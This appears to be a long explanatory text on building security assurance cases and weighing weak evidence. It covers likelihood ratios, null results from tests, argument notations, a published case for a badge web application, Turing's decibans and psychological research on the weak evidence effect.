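Developers often point out that a product has never had a security incident. Weinstock and Lipson warn that this may mean only that the owner cannot detect attacks, or that nobody attacked during the period. They mention owners who keep no logs, never read their logs, or store them where an intruder can erase or alter them. Target, for instance, still did not know of its breach a month after the attackers reportedly got in.

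The rule for null results also applies to incident records, which reveal a flaw only if someone attacks, the attack exploits the flaw, and the owner notices. With invented probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, *d* is 0.06 and the ratio for a clean year is 1.06. A service under almost constant attack, with skilled staff watching it, might have probabilities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, which would give a *d* of about 0.68 and a ratio of about 3. A developer who cites a clean year as evidence should therefore show how often people attacked the product and how many staged attacks its monitoring detected.

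A fall in reported vulnerabilities has the same weakness. In another of Weinstock and Lipson's examples, reports have halved in each of the last two years, and the developer claims that security is improving. The decline could also have happened because researchers lost interest in the product. The example therefore includes a second item of evidence, a report on what the developer did to improve its process.

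Weinstock and Lipson conclude that penetration tests and counts of incidents or vulnerabilities can never provide the high assurance that mission-critical systems need. The rule supports this conclusion for claims about whole systems, because nobody can show that *d* is close to 1. "Never" is harder to defend for a claim as narrow as the one about the login form. Incident records also have the practical drawback that a bad one appears only after the damage has been done.

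### The meaning of 4,602 tests without a failure

Safety engineers sometimes use null results to support a precise numerical claim. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a software system for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Its failure rate had to be below one in a thousand demands, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown. The target was modest because the reactor had other lines of defence, including a simple backup system without software. The licensing decision rested on other arguments, but the power company offered to demonstrate the failure rate by running the software on simulated demands.

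If the software fails on each demand with probability *p*, it survives *n* demands with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001, this falls just below 1 per cent at 4,603 demands. Software that fails once in a thousand demands, or more often, would therefore have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing a test of that length.

A degree of belief in the claim also requires a starting point. Littlewood and Wright consider an assessor who knows nothing about the software and treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* demands without a failure, her confidence is

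$$P(p < 0.001 \mid n \text{ successes}) = 1 - 0.999^{\,n+1}$$

which first reaches 99 per cent at *n* = 4,602. She started with a confidence of only 0.1 per cent, so the tests have multiplied the odds by almost 100,000.

The tests are much weaker evidence for claims that sound similar. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the software will survive its next 1,000 demands is only about 82 per cent. The tests are also weak evidence against faults that very rarely cause failures. A fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 demands has about a 63 per cent chance of causing none in 4,602 tests. Passing them all is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the software has no fault as if it has that one.

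The 99 per cent figure holds only if the demands are statistically independent, so that a failure on one does not change the chance of a failure on the next. The simulated demands must also occur in the same proportions as real ones, and the oracle must recognise every failure.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, show how much the strength of test results can depend on the oracle. In one numerical example, an assessor is initially 99.6 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The software then passes 17,921 tests, and her confidence falls to 67 per cent. She had expected even acceptable software to fail about seven times in that many tests, so the perfect record makes her suspect the oracle. Her probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6 to 47 per cent. She also believes that a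 faulty oracle often goes with a faulty specification, and so with bad software. Littlewood and Wright searched for numbers that would produce this effect, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. The example does show that a perfect test record can weaken a claim, and that evidence about the oracle may be more useful than another thousand tests.

The assessor must also know about earlier attempts at the test. Any software that sometimes succeeds will eventually pass a test of fixed length if the developer can repeat it often enough. Littlewood and Wright therefore change the length of the next test after each failure. Software that fails on its first demand must survive another 6,634 demands after the repair, while software that fails on its 4,602nd needs to survive only another 2,033. Their rule ignores the possibility that the repair introduces a new fault.

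An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption that inputs occur in the same proportions in use as in the tests. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, note that the proportions may differ even in ordinary operation, and offer a way to adjust the bound. Suppose that 4,602 tests cover 100 types of input equally, about 46 tests for each, without a failure. An attacker who can choose the type will use whichever works best for him, and 46 tests without a failure justify 99 per cent confidence only that the failure rate for that type is below about one in ten.

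The calculation also assumes that, within each type, inputs arrive at random. If module X fails on one input that ordinary users send once in a billion requests, it will almost certainly pass all 4,602 tests. An attacker who discovers that input can send it every time. He can also use the module's response to one attempt to choose the next, so his attempts are not independent. The 4,602 tests remain good evidence that module X serves its ordinary users reliably, which is part of the claim that it is available, but they are very weak evidence that nobody can break into it.

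### How evidence ages

The strength of an item can change after the developer files it, because the claim is usually about the current system. Suppose a penetration test of version 1.1 had a *d* of 0.5 for coding defects in that version. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a defect in version 1.4 was introduced after the test, *d* for the current version is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the ratio drops from 2 to 1.43. The developer can limit this loss by recording what changed and retesting the changed parts.

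Old tests that found no flaws also become weaker evidence as attackers' tools improve, even if the code stays the same, because attackers become able to find or exploit flaws that were once too hard and that the old testers would probably have missed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which two recent OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while an older one failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error made the models' task easier.

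## Connecting the evidence to the claim, step by step

Developers usually have documents before they have an argument, so it is tempting to start from the documents and write claims to fit them. In a case written that way, every claim has support and nobody asks about the image library. Working down from the claim makes such omissions easier to see. Goodenough and colleagues recommend that order, which comes to six steps:

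1. Fix the top claim, and keep the means out of it. A claim that a system is secure "through the use of a virtual private network" mixes the conclusion with part of its support.
2. Divide the claim into subclaims that are easier to support.
3. Write down why the claim must be true if all the subclaims are true.
4. Divide again where necessary, and attach evidence once a document can support a subclaim directly.
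5. Record the assumptions and side-claims on which each step relies.
6. Mark every subclaim that still has no support.

People disagree about how small the steps should be. Goodenough and colleagues prefer too many steps to too few, because a step that is obvious to the writer may not be obvious to the reader. In *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern*, Wheeler (2018) endorses a warning from the case for an unnamed defence system that writers tend to take tiny steps to leave no gaps in the logic, which makes a large case hard to follow. A reasonable compromise is to add a step only where it exposes an assumption that could fail.

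### Four ways to divide a claim

In *Security Assurance Cases*, Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020) reviewed 51 papers, which contained 26 approaches to building a case. Eight papers divided claims using an analysis of threats, vulnerabilities, assets or risks. Five used requirements, five used security properties such as confidentiality, four used goals and three used components or features. These counts show what researchers have proposed, but they don't show which way of dividing claims leaves out the least.

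Suppose the claim is that the whole online service containing module X is acceptably secure. A developer can divide this claim by threat, with one subclaim for each possible attack, such as guessing passwords, injecting commands or flooding the service with requests. This shows what each defence is for and reveals any that waste money because they counter no threat. But the list contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. Published catalogues of attacks help, although Wheeler finds that people new to security still struggle to see a system as an attacker does.

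Division by asset starts from the things worth protecting, such as passwords and customers' images. Following an asset through the system can reveal copies of it, such as a nightly backup that is much easier to steal than the database. However, an attacker may want something the owner never listed, such as the server's computing power. The developer must also decide how finely to divide the assets. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) describes a method by Luburic and colleagues, who acknowledged that it has this difficulty. If "customer data" is a single asset, the case may hide the difference between a nickname and a home address, but a separate subclaim for every field would make the case very large.

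With one subclaim per component, a part that nobody has examined is easy to spot. Engineers also find this division natural because they already know the design. However, two components that are sound individually can be insecure together. Module X's developers might assume that the library checks an image's size, while the library's developers assume that the caller does. Wheeler therefore calls security an emergent property, one that arises from all the components, their interactions and their surroundings.

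Dividing a case by requirement is convenient because a customer can check whether each requirement has support. But requirements mostly describe what a system must do, and many vulnerabilities are things it does beyond that. A specification that requires a login form may not require the form to treat every username as data. A case divided by requirement therefore also needs a subclaim that the requirements are the right ones. Weinstock and Lipson support this subclaim with a document that records how and why the developers chose the requirements.

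A developer can divide the claim one way to build the case and another way to check it. If the claim is divided by component, for example, the developer can go through a list of threats and look for the subclaim that deals with each. A threat that no subclaim deals with points to an omission.

### Warrants and diagrams

Step 3 is the easiest for writers to skip. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished the facts behind a conclusion from the general rule that justifies drawing the conclusion from them, which he called a warrant. For module X, one fact is that the scanning tool gave no warnings, and the conclusion is that the code contains no buffer overflows. The warrant is that code on which this tool gives no warnings rarely contains a buffer overflow. Once the developer writes the warrant down, a reviewer can challenge it, and the developer can support it by running the tool on code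 with known overflows.

The step from subclaims to a larger claim also needs a warrant, usually that the list of subclaims is complete. Mohamad notes that Toulmin's model is structured like a security case but has limitations for complex arguments.

Most diagrams of security cases use one of two notations. Of the 51 papers that Mohamad and colleagues reviewed, 26 suggested Goal Structuring Notation and nine suggested Claims-Arguments-Evidence. In both, the main claim is at the top and the evidence is at the bottom.

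| Element | Goal Structuring Notation | Claims-Arguments-Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | rectangle, called a goal | oval |
| Reasoning | parallelogram, called a strategy | rounded rectangle, called an argument |
| Evidence | circle, called a solution | rectangle |

So a rectangle means a claim in one notation and evidence in the other. Goal Structuring Notation also has a box with two rounded sides for context, such as the definition of a term, and a small diamond that goes under a claim the writer has not yet developed.

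A strategy such as "Argue over each component" describes how the writer divided the claim, but it is not a warrant, because it gives no reason to think that the list of components is complete. Goodenough and colleagues treat strategies as optional and point out that removing one leaves the argument unchanged. The writer can put the missing reason in a separate symbol, called a justification, or in the accompanying text.

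### The written case for module X

The top claim, taken from Weinstock and Lipson, is that module X contains none of the common coding defects that lead to vulnerabilities. The developer adds as context that "module X" means version 1.4, including the purchased image library, and that "common" means on the CWE/SANS Top 25, a published list of software weaknesses. The developer doesn't need to describe the attacker or the settings, because the claim is that the defects do not exist.

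He first divides the claim by component, into subclaims about the team's own code, the library, and how the code calls the library. The warrant is that version 1.4 contains nothing else, which he could support with a build log.

All four documents in the file concern the team's own code. Weinstock and Lipson recommend presenting each item of evidence in a template with at least five fields: the evidence, its type, the claim it supports, the assumptions and the argument. The table adapts their entry for the certificates, and the other three entries are illustrative.

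| | Certificates | Code review | Static analysis | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Every programmer on the team passed a secure coding course | Reviewers found no defects in version 1.2 | The tool gave no warnings on version 1.3 | Testers found no vulnerabilities in version 1.1, but crashed it twice |
| Type | People: competence | Process: implementation | Technology: analysis | Technology: test results |
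| Claim supported | The programmers could avoid the defects | The programmers did avoid them | The code has no defect that matches the tool's rules | Hostile input from the network exposes no defect |
| Assumptions | The course is thorough and up to date; passing it requires learning, not just attendance | The reviewers were competent and read all the code closely | The rules work, and nobody had switched any off | The testers tried enough kinds of malformed input |
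| Argument | People who know these mistakes make fewer of them | An experienced reader would notice most of them | The tool applies every rule to every line | Many defects show themselves when the program runs |

In their own entry, Weinstock and Lipson use the certificates to support the entire claim about module X, but argue only that the programmers are competent. The step from competence to that claim depends on the assumption that the team applied what it had learned to this code. In the table, the certificates support a smaller claim, and the assumption becomes the claim that the review supports.

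The other items also fill gaps. The reviewers' attention fades over thousands of lines, but the tool applies its rules equally strictly to every line. The tool can find only defects it has rules for, while the reviewers also looked for anything else suspicious. The penetration testers ran the program, which neither the reviewers nor the tool did.

Weinstock and Lipson want as few assumptions as possible, because a reader who doubts an assumption will doubt the argument. They suggest using an assurance case for the course to support the assumption that it is thorough. This would rarely be worth the effort for evidence as weak as the certificates. A review of the code is more direct evidence of what matters, which is whether the programmers avoided the defects.

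The whole case, in outline, is as follows:

- Top claim: version 1.4 of module X contains none of the listed defects.
  - A. The team's own code contains none of them.
    - A1. The programmers could avoid them. Evidence: certificates.
    - A2. The programmers did avoid them. Evidence: code review.
    - A3. No defect that matches the tool's rules remains. Evidence: static analysis.
    - A4. Hostile input from the network exposes no defect. Evidence: penetration test. Evidence against: two unexplained crashes.
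    - Side-claim: later changes to the code introduced no defects. Unsupported.
  - B. The image library contains none of them. Unsupported.
  - C. The team's code calls the library without creating one. Unsupported.

The top claim is true only if A, B and C are all true. A can be true even if A1 is false, because untrained programmers can produce a clean module by luck or great care. A1 to A4 are different grounds for believing A, and the outline does not show how much they support it together. An assessor can judge that informally or try to estimate it with probabilities.

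The assessor had already learned about the neglected library, the three old versions and the crashes from the phone call. The outline adds the calls between the code and the library, which nobody had thought to test. It also raises a question about A1. The certificates belong to the present team, but a programmer who left last year may have written the network interface, or a present member may have written it before taking the course.

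The evidence has another gap. In one of their patterns, Goodenough and colleagues ask for at least one of code review, static analysis and tests with invalid input for each type of defect, and for two or three if the defect could do serious harm. They also advise the developer to explain any omission. Suppose the tool has rules for only 15 of the 25 listed defects. The review of version 1.2 may then be the only evidence for most of the other ten, because the penetration testers were looking for ways to read other customers' data.

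The developer can close some of these gaps by scanning and reviewing version 1.4. The library is harder to check, because its supplier may not release the source code. Wheeler suggests asking for it under a confidentiality agreement, or analysing and attacking the compiled program. If neither gives enough confidence, the developer could restrict what the library is allowed to do or replace it. Restricting the library would make the product safer but wouldn't support B, because any defects would still be there, even if they were harmless. The developer would then have to change the top claim to one about the damage an attacker could do.

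Colours can mark the gaps in a large case. Wheeler describes a scheme from the case for the defence system in which evidence is green if complete and adequate, yellow if incomplete or planned, and red if inadequate, overdue or missing. A claim becomes red only if all or nearly all of the items below it are red. This rule is too lenient when every subclaim has to be true. A top claim with nine green subclaims and one red one would not be red, even though an essential subclaim lacks adequate support. A claim that depends on all its subclaims should take the colour of the worst one.

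### A published case

Few real security cases are public, because most owners regard them as confidential. Wheeler's paper presents a public one, for a web application that awards badges to open-source software projects. Developers use the application to record which good practices they follow, and can display the badge if they meet the criteria. The badge began under the Core Infrastructure Initiative and is now named after the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

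The top claim is that the system is "adequately secure against moderate threats". Wheeler divides it into two subclaims. One is that the developers have identified the security requirements and that the system's functions meet them. These requirements cover confidentiality, integrity, availability and access control. Almost all the application's data is public, so confidentiality mainly concerns passwords, login tokens and email addresses.

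The other subclaim is that the developers have built security into every process in the software's life, including design, coding, testing, operation and maintenance. Wheeler adds it partly because any of these processes can introduce a failure, and partly to avoid repetition. Sound design principles, for example, support almost every requirement, so he argues for them once. He also warns that attention to processes can distract people from results, since a company may have an excellent process for hiring programmers and still employ nobody who can write secure code.

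Many of the argument boxes in his diagrams contain only a label, such as "Security in design", and the reasoning is in the text. He does state a warrant in the part on implementation: most vulnerabilities that arise in coding come from common types of error or misconfiguration, so countering those greatly reduces the risk. Below it are 13 types of flaw, combined from two editions of the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list for web applications. This warrant suits a claim of adequate security against moderate threats, but it would not support the claim about module X, because a defect can remain even when the risk is greatly reduced.

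One of the smallest claims is that the application reveals a user's email address only to that user and to administrators. Wheeler lists the four ways in which an address could get out:

- The application sends email. Each message goes to a single user, sometimes with a copy to an administrator.
- Some pages display users' details. They include the address only if the viewer is that user or an administrator. Four automated tests check this, for visitors who have not logged in and for users logged in as somebody else, in each of two output formats.
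- A summary of reminders contains addresses. Only administrators can open it, and another automated test checks that the application turns everyone else away.
- The page for resetting a password contains the address in a hidden field. To reach it, a visitor needs a code that the application has sent to that same address.

He also supplies a search command that finds the places where the code uses an address, so that a reader can check the list. This is unusually good evidence, because a sceptic can repeat the search and run the tests in a few minutes. It still depends on the side-claim that the search finds every use. The command matches only lines where "user" comes before ".email", so it would miss a line that reached the address through a variable called "owner". The developers also encrypt the stored addresses, which protects them if someone copies the database but doesn't stop a page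 from displaying an address to the wrong person.

The certification in the case is much weaker evidence. The application has earned the badge that it awards, which shows that its developers follow their own advice. Even so, the case has become a model for others. ONAP, a networking project, quotes a badge criterion that calls for an assurance case and suggests the application's own as a useful example. Wheeler himself says that an assurance case does not guarantee that a system is adequately secure, and that stakeholders may disagree about whether a given case is good enough.

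### Collecting evidence during development

Some of the best support for a claim comes from decisions that are easy to make only at the start. If the developer of module X had chosen a memory-safe language, which prevents a program from writing outside its allotted memory, he would have ruled out most buffer overflows before anyone wrote any code. Rewriting the finished module in such a language could take more work than producing all four items of evidence. Developers who draft a security case during design can see how much work a choice of language would save them later.

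Developers can also produce some evidence before they write any code. Weinstock and Lipson give the example of simulating attacks on a model of the system, which can reveal a mistake while it is still easy to correct. The simulation is useful only if the model resembles the system closely enough, which developers can check later by testing the real software. Certifiers can read an early draft of the case and say what further evidence they will want.

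A record's quality depends on details that take a minute to write down at the time. Weinstock and Lipson want the record of a test result to include the modules and versions concerned, the date and time, and the signature of someone responsible, preferably digital. They also recommend a short explanation of what the result means for the security requirements, because raw output may be unintelligible a few years later.

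Developers can recreate some evidence later. If the team kept the source code, the tool and its settings, anyone can scan version 1.3 again. But nobody can find out for certain what a programmer knew on the day she wrote a function. The reasons for a design and the alternatives the designers rejected are also easy to lose. People may remember some of this, but by then they know how the product turned out and may have an interest in the answer.

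A team that archives only its final, clean reports also loses the history of the defects it corrected. Goodenough and colleagues advise keeping that history because it can show gaps in the programmers' training and suggest where to look for similar defects in other products.

Companies often lack anyone to coordinate this work. Mohamad and colleagues held seven focus groups with practitioners from six organisations in safety-critical industries. They found that teams mostly handled security evidence on their own, without an organisation-wide framework, and that the difficulties were more organisational than technical.

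Starting early creates extra work, since the developers must revise the case whenever the design changes. Goodenough and colleagues expect fewer late repairs and fewer breaches to make up for this work, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet gathered hard evidence for this. The benefit they describe after release is easier to see. When the developer changes the network interface in version 1.5, he can look up which subclaims rely on the old one and repeat only the work that supports them. If an attacker breaks in, investigators can use the same document to find which subclaim was false or which warrant failed.

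## How weak items add up when they are independent

Certificates, a code review, a scan and a penetration test all bear on whether module X contains a common coding defect, and none of them alone would persuade a careful assessor. Bayes' rule gives their combined strength, provided that the assessor can put a likelihood ratio on each item and that the items are independent. In terms of odds, the rule for a claim *c* and an item of evidence *e* is

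$$\frac{P(c \mid e)}{P(\neg c \mid e)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(\neg c)} \times \frac{P(e \mid c)}{P(e \mid \neg c)}$$

The new odds, on the left, are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

### Why the ratios multiply

Once the assessor has counted one item, her new odds become the prior odds for the next. But she now knows the first result, so the ratio for the second item has to take it into account. For two items, the combined ratio is

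$$\frac{P(e_1, e_2 \mid c)}{P(e_1, e_2 \mid \neg c)} = \frac{P(e_1 \mid c)}{P(e_1 \mid \neg c)} \times \frac{P(e_2 \mid e_1, c)}{P(e_2 \mid e_1, \neg c)}$$

This is true of any two items. For this purpose, they are independent if knowing the first result would not change the probability of the second, whether the claim is true or false. Then *e*₁ drops out of the last fraction, which becomes the second item's own likelihood ratio, and the combined ratio is the product of the two items' ratios. The same reasoning extends to any number of items.

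The two conditions require only that the results are unrelated once it is settled whether the module has defects. This is easy to confuse with the results being unrelated overall. A clean review and a clean scan are related overall even when the reviewers and the tool work in completely different ways, because a clean review makes it more probable that the module has no defects, and so more probable that the scan will be clean too.

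If the searches never raise false alarms, one of the conditions holds automatically for null results, because a module without defects passes every search. The other condition concerns defective modules, and it fails if the tool is unusually likely to miss a defect that the reviewers miss.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo gives an example of weak evidence in NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013). One bag holds 45 caramels and 55 red sweets, and another holds 55 caramels and 45 green ones. Somebody has forgotten which bag is which and draws a sweet from one of them. A red or green sweet would show which bag it was. A caramel is only 55 / 45, or 1.22, times as likely to come from the second bag as from the first, so it raises the probability of the second bag from 50 to 55 per cent.

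If he puts the caramel back, shakes the bag and draws again, each further caramel multiplies the odds by another 1.22, and fifteen in a row bring them to about 20 to 1. This multiplication is valid only if he shakes the bag before each draw, because otherwise he may be drawing the same caramel fifteen times.

### Turing's decibans

Multiplying many ratios by hand is tedious, so Alan Turing added their logarithms instead while working at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War. He devised a procedure there for attacking the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. It involved checking whether two encrypted messages, lined up in a certain way, had gone through the machine at the same settings. Clerks punched the messages into long sheets of paper, slid one sheet over the other and counted the places where the letters matched.

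If the alignment was wrong, letters matched about once in 26 places. If it was right, they matched about once in 17, because German uses some letters much more often than others. A match therefore had a ratio of 26 / 17, or 1.53, in favour of the alignment. A mismatch had a ratio of about 0.98, very slightly against it.

Turing called a factor of ten a ban and a tenth of a ban a deciban. He took the name from Banbury, where printers made the sheets. I. J. Good, his statistical assistant, developed his own logarithmic measure, "weight of evidence", from this method. Good thought a deciban was about the smallest change in the strength of evidence that a person could notice.

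A match was worth about 1.85 decibans and a mismatch about −0.09. Suppose the sheets overlap by 260 letters and 20 of them match. The matches add 36.9 decibans and the 240 mismatches take away 22.3, which leaves 14.6 decibans, or a ratio of about 29. No single letter had a ratio above 1.53. (Matches in real text tend to come in runs, so the codebreakers scored a run differently from the same number of scattered matches.)

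A ratio of 29 could still leave the alignment improbable. If only one of 500 possible alignments was right, the prior odds were 1 to 499 and the new odds are 29 to 499, which is a probability of about 5 per cent.

### Twenty to one on module X

To apply this to module X, suppose the developer has closed the gaps in the file. The supplier has released the source code of the image library. Reviewers have read all of version 1.4, including the library, and found no defects. The scanning tool has given no warnings on the same code, and the new penetration test of version 1.4 found nothing. The two old crashes remain unexplained, and the assessor leaves them aside at first.

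She judges that 60 per cent of teams behind clean modules hold the certificates, compared with 50 per cent of teams behind defective ones, which gives a ratio of 1.2. For the other items she needs *d*, the probability that the search would expose a defective module, because a clean result has a ratio of 1 / (1 − *d*). All the numbers are illustrative.

| Item | *d* | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Confidence from this item alone, starting at 50% | Confidence after this item and those above it, starting at 50% | The same, starting at 10% |
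|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | – | 1.2 | 0.8 | 55% | 55% | 12% |
| Code review | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 71% | 75% | 25% |
| Static analysis | 0.7 | 3.33 | 5.2 | 77% | 91% | 53% |
| Penetration test | 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 67% | 95% | 69% |

The four ratios multiply to 20, and their weights add up to 13 decibans. Starting from even odds, the best single item leaves a doubt of 23 per cent, while the four together leave less than 5 per cent.

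Counting modules gives the same result. Strigini (2004) notes in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases* that people seem to judge probabilities much better when they can count events. Suppose there are 100 clean modules and 100 defective ones, and that certified teams wrote 60 of the clean modules and 50 of the defective ones. Those 60 clean modules pass every search. Of the 50 defective ones, the reviewers miss the defects in 20, the tool misses those in 6 of the 20, and the penetration testers miss those in 3 of the 6. So 63 modules have a file like module X's, and 60 of them are clean.

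The order of the items does not change the total, but it does change how useful each one appears. The penetration test doubles the odds wherever it comes, but it raises confidence by 17 percentage points when it comes first and by only 4 when it comes last. A manager who looked only at the 4-point gain might decide not to pay for the test next time, even though it cut the remaining doubt almost in half, from 9.1 to 4.8 per cent.

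Evidence against the claim enters the same calculation with a ratio below 1. Suppose the assessor thinks that unexplained crashes like the two in the old penetration test occur in 5 per cent of clean modules and 40 per cent of defective ones, a ratio of 1/8. If she treats the crashes as independent of the other items, they reduce the combined ratio from 20 to 2.5 and her confidence from 95 to 71 per cent. This more than cancels the combined contribution of the code review and the penetration test, so it would be well worth paying an engineer to find the cause of the crashes.

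### The starting point

An assessor who begins at 10 per cent has prior odds of 1 to 9. Without the crashes, the same four items bring her to 20 to 9, or 69 per cent. She imagines 100 clean modules and 900 defective ones. As before, 60 of the clean ones have a file like module X's, but so do 27 of the defective ones.

The evidence is equally strong for both assessors. One ends with a doubt of about 5 per cent and the other with 31 per cent because they began with different opinions about modules of this sort. If a report on module X gave only the final figure, readers could not tell how much of it came from the evidence, so the report should give the combined ratio and the prior separately. Assessors who disagree about the prior may still agree that the evidence changes the odds by a factor of 20, and a customer can apply that factor to her own prior.

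The low prior is probably more realistic, because a single mistake anywhere in the code makes the claim false. The developer's records could supply a figure. If close examination had found five of 50 earlier modules of similar size to be free of such defects, 10 per cent would be a reasonable starting point. The assessor should then check whether the teams behind those 50 modules also held the certificates. If they did, the prior already reflects the training, and multiplying by 1.2 would count it twice.

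To get from 10 to 95 per cent, the assessor would need a combined ratio of 171, more than eight times what the file provides. Three more tests as good as the penetration test would bring her very close to 95 per cent, but only if they were independent of it and of each other. That independence is hard to achieve when similar people do similar work.

This applies when several items support one claim. When several claims must all be true, their probabilities multiply instead, so each additional claim lowers the overall probability.

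### What quantity cannot do

Items with a ratio of 1 leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. If the employer sends all its staff on the secure coding course, adding certificates for the testers, managers and other staff does not make the claim any more probable. A security policy that every supplier publishes does not support this claim either, although it may have other uses.

Items with ratios barely above 1 are harder to use. If a hundred independent items each had a ratio of 1.02, their combined ratio would be about 7.2, higher than that of any single item in module X's file. But nobody can judge a ratio that precisely. If the true ratio were 1.00, the hundred items would not change the odds, and if it were 0.98, they would divide the odds by about 7.5. An assessor who cannot say whether an item favours the claim should give it a ratio of 1, however many similar items there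 are.

Strigini observes that many kinds of evidence, such as conformity with the requirements of a standard, are clearly relevant although nobody knows how much they should weigh. He also thinks that people find it hard to accept that a case built on all their evidence may be no stronger than one built on part of it. An organisation that has spent a great deal on collecting documents naturally wants each of them to add some support to the claim, and this can lead the people writing the argument to overstate what the evidence shows.

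### Bricks, walls and evidential force

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, even a weak item of evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The official notes to the rule support this low threshold with a maxim from Charles McCormick's treatise on evidence: "A brick is not a wall." An item can be relevant without proving the fact by itself.

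An item is relevant if its ratio differs from 1. Whether all the items together are sufficient is a separate question, which the court decides later by a stricter standard. A reviewer of module X who confused relevance with sufficiency might reject each of the four items because none of them proves the claim by itself, or she might accept the claim just because every document in the file is relevant to it.

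The maxim leaves open how many weak items are enough. For a security case, that depends on how much harm a false claim could do, so somebody has to set the required confidence before the review. A judge may exclude relevant evidence if the time it would waste, or its needless repetition, substantially outweighs its value. A developer would have equally good reason to leave out a document with a ratio of 1.02.

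In software engineering, Shari Lawrence Pfleeger discussed the strength of combined evidence under the name "evidential force" in *Soup or Art?* (2005). She was writing for project managers, who often rely on common wisdom or vendors' hype when they choose tools and techniques. She examined the kinds of evidence available to them and showed how to build and strengthen arguments based on it. Weinstock and Lipson later used the same term for security cases.

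The likelihood ratio gives evidential force an exact meaning, at least for independent items. It also explains why Pfleeger's managers should distrust hype. Vendors publish success stories about tools that work and tools that do not, so such a story has a ratio close to 1, and even ten of them together add little evidence. A trial in which the tool could have failed publicly would be stronger evidence. Multiplying the ratios is easy, but finding good values for them is much harder, since few organisations know what share of defects their own reviewers miss.

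### Weak support that lowers belief

A supporting item has a ratio above 1, so it should raise an assessor's confidence at least slightly. But in five experiments published in 2011, the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found that weak support made people less confident than no support did. They called this the weak evidence effect.

*The ''Weak Evidence Effect''* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes an experiment on the US elections of November 2010. About a month before the vote, 98 people answered questions. Some read only that elections for the House of Representatives were coming up. Others also read that a Republican candidate in a hotly contested Colorado district had won the endorsement of the state's largest newspaper. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the Republicans were to win control of the House. The average was 64.8 without the endorsement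 and 56.3 with it, according to NHPR. A separate group had agreed that the endorsement favoured a Republican win.

The participants also chose between a guaranteed 10 dollars and a gamble that paid 30 dollars if the Republicans won the House. The gamble has the higher expected payoff for anyone who puts the probability of a Republican win above one third, as both groups did, yet those who had read about the endorsement were less likely to take it. The Republicans won the House, although the endorsed candidate lost.

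Other experiments had the same design. In one described by Brown University (2011), people judged how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025, and those who first read about a $250 tax credit gave lower answers. Fang and Li (2025), in *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty*, quote a question about whether Afghanistan would have a stable government in five years. Reading about a European pledge of 9,000 troops lowered the ratings, although people who judged the pledge separately thought it made stability more likely.

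Fernbach and his colleagues attribute the effect to people forgetting other causes. Someone who reads about the tax credit thinks about how little it can do and neglects fuel prices, better batteries and everything else that might sell electric cars. Suppose the other causes would produce the outcome with probability 0.4, and the credit alone with probability 0.05. If the causes work independently, the right answer is 1 − 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.43. A person who considers only the credit would answer 0.05, and one who partly forgets the other causes would answer somewhere between 0.05 and 0.43.

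*Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, a later paper, reports that people neglect other causes when they predict an effect from a cause, but much less when they infer a cause from its effect. Module X has both kinds of evidence, since the certificates point to a cause of clean code and a clean scan is an effect of it. If the finding carries over to security reviewers, the certificates are the item most likely to wrongly lower their confidence.

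The paper also suggests a remedy. In one experiment, people neglected some causes even with a diagram of them in view, but in another they came close to the right answers when the researchers stated whether each alternative cause was present or absent. A developer could therefore mention the certificates in the same sentence as the review that checked the code. The participants were reasoning about invented categories, such as unfamiliar kinds of star, so it is only a reasonable guess that this would help reviewers.

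Averaging is another way to underrate weak support. According to *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, weak support can dilute very strong evidence just as irrelevant facts can, as if people averaged the items instead of adding them. A reviewer who averaged the four separate confidences for module X would arrive at 67 per cent instead of 95. The developer could then raise that figure to 72 per cent by removing the certificates.

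### When a weak item should lower belief

People are sometimes right to lose confidence after hearing something mildly favourable. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) asked 95 students whether a university should accept an applicant to study mathematics. Ratings fell when the applicant's mathematics teacher wrote only that he was punctual and did his best to look smart. The same remark raised ratings when the teacher had first praised his mathematical ability, and had no reliable effect when it came alone from a tutor who met him once a term.

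The remark about punctuality slightly favours James. The teacher's silence about mathematics is separate evidence and counts heavily against him, because a teacher who could praise his mathematics would almost certainly have done so. Silence lowers belief in a claim whenever it is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The tutor would probably say nothing about mathematics in either case, so his silence has a likelihood ratio near 1. The result for the teacher who began with strong praise also conflicts with simple averaging, under which the weak remark would have lowered the ratings.

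*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested how far this depends on what people expect of the person presenting the evidence. Two contestants could see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that were hidden from a judge. Each contestant could show the judge one stick. One wanted the judge to conclude that the average length of the five was above five inches, and the other wanted the opposite conclusion. The 723 participants first said which stick each contestant would choose to show, and then acted as the judge.

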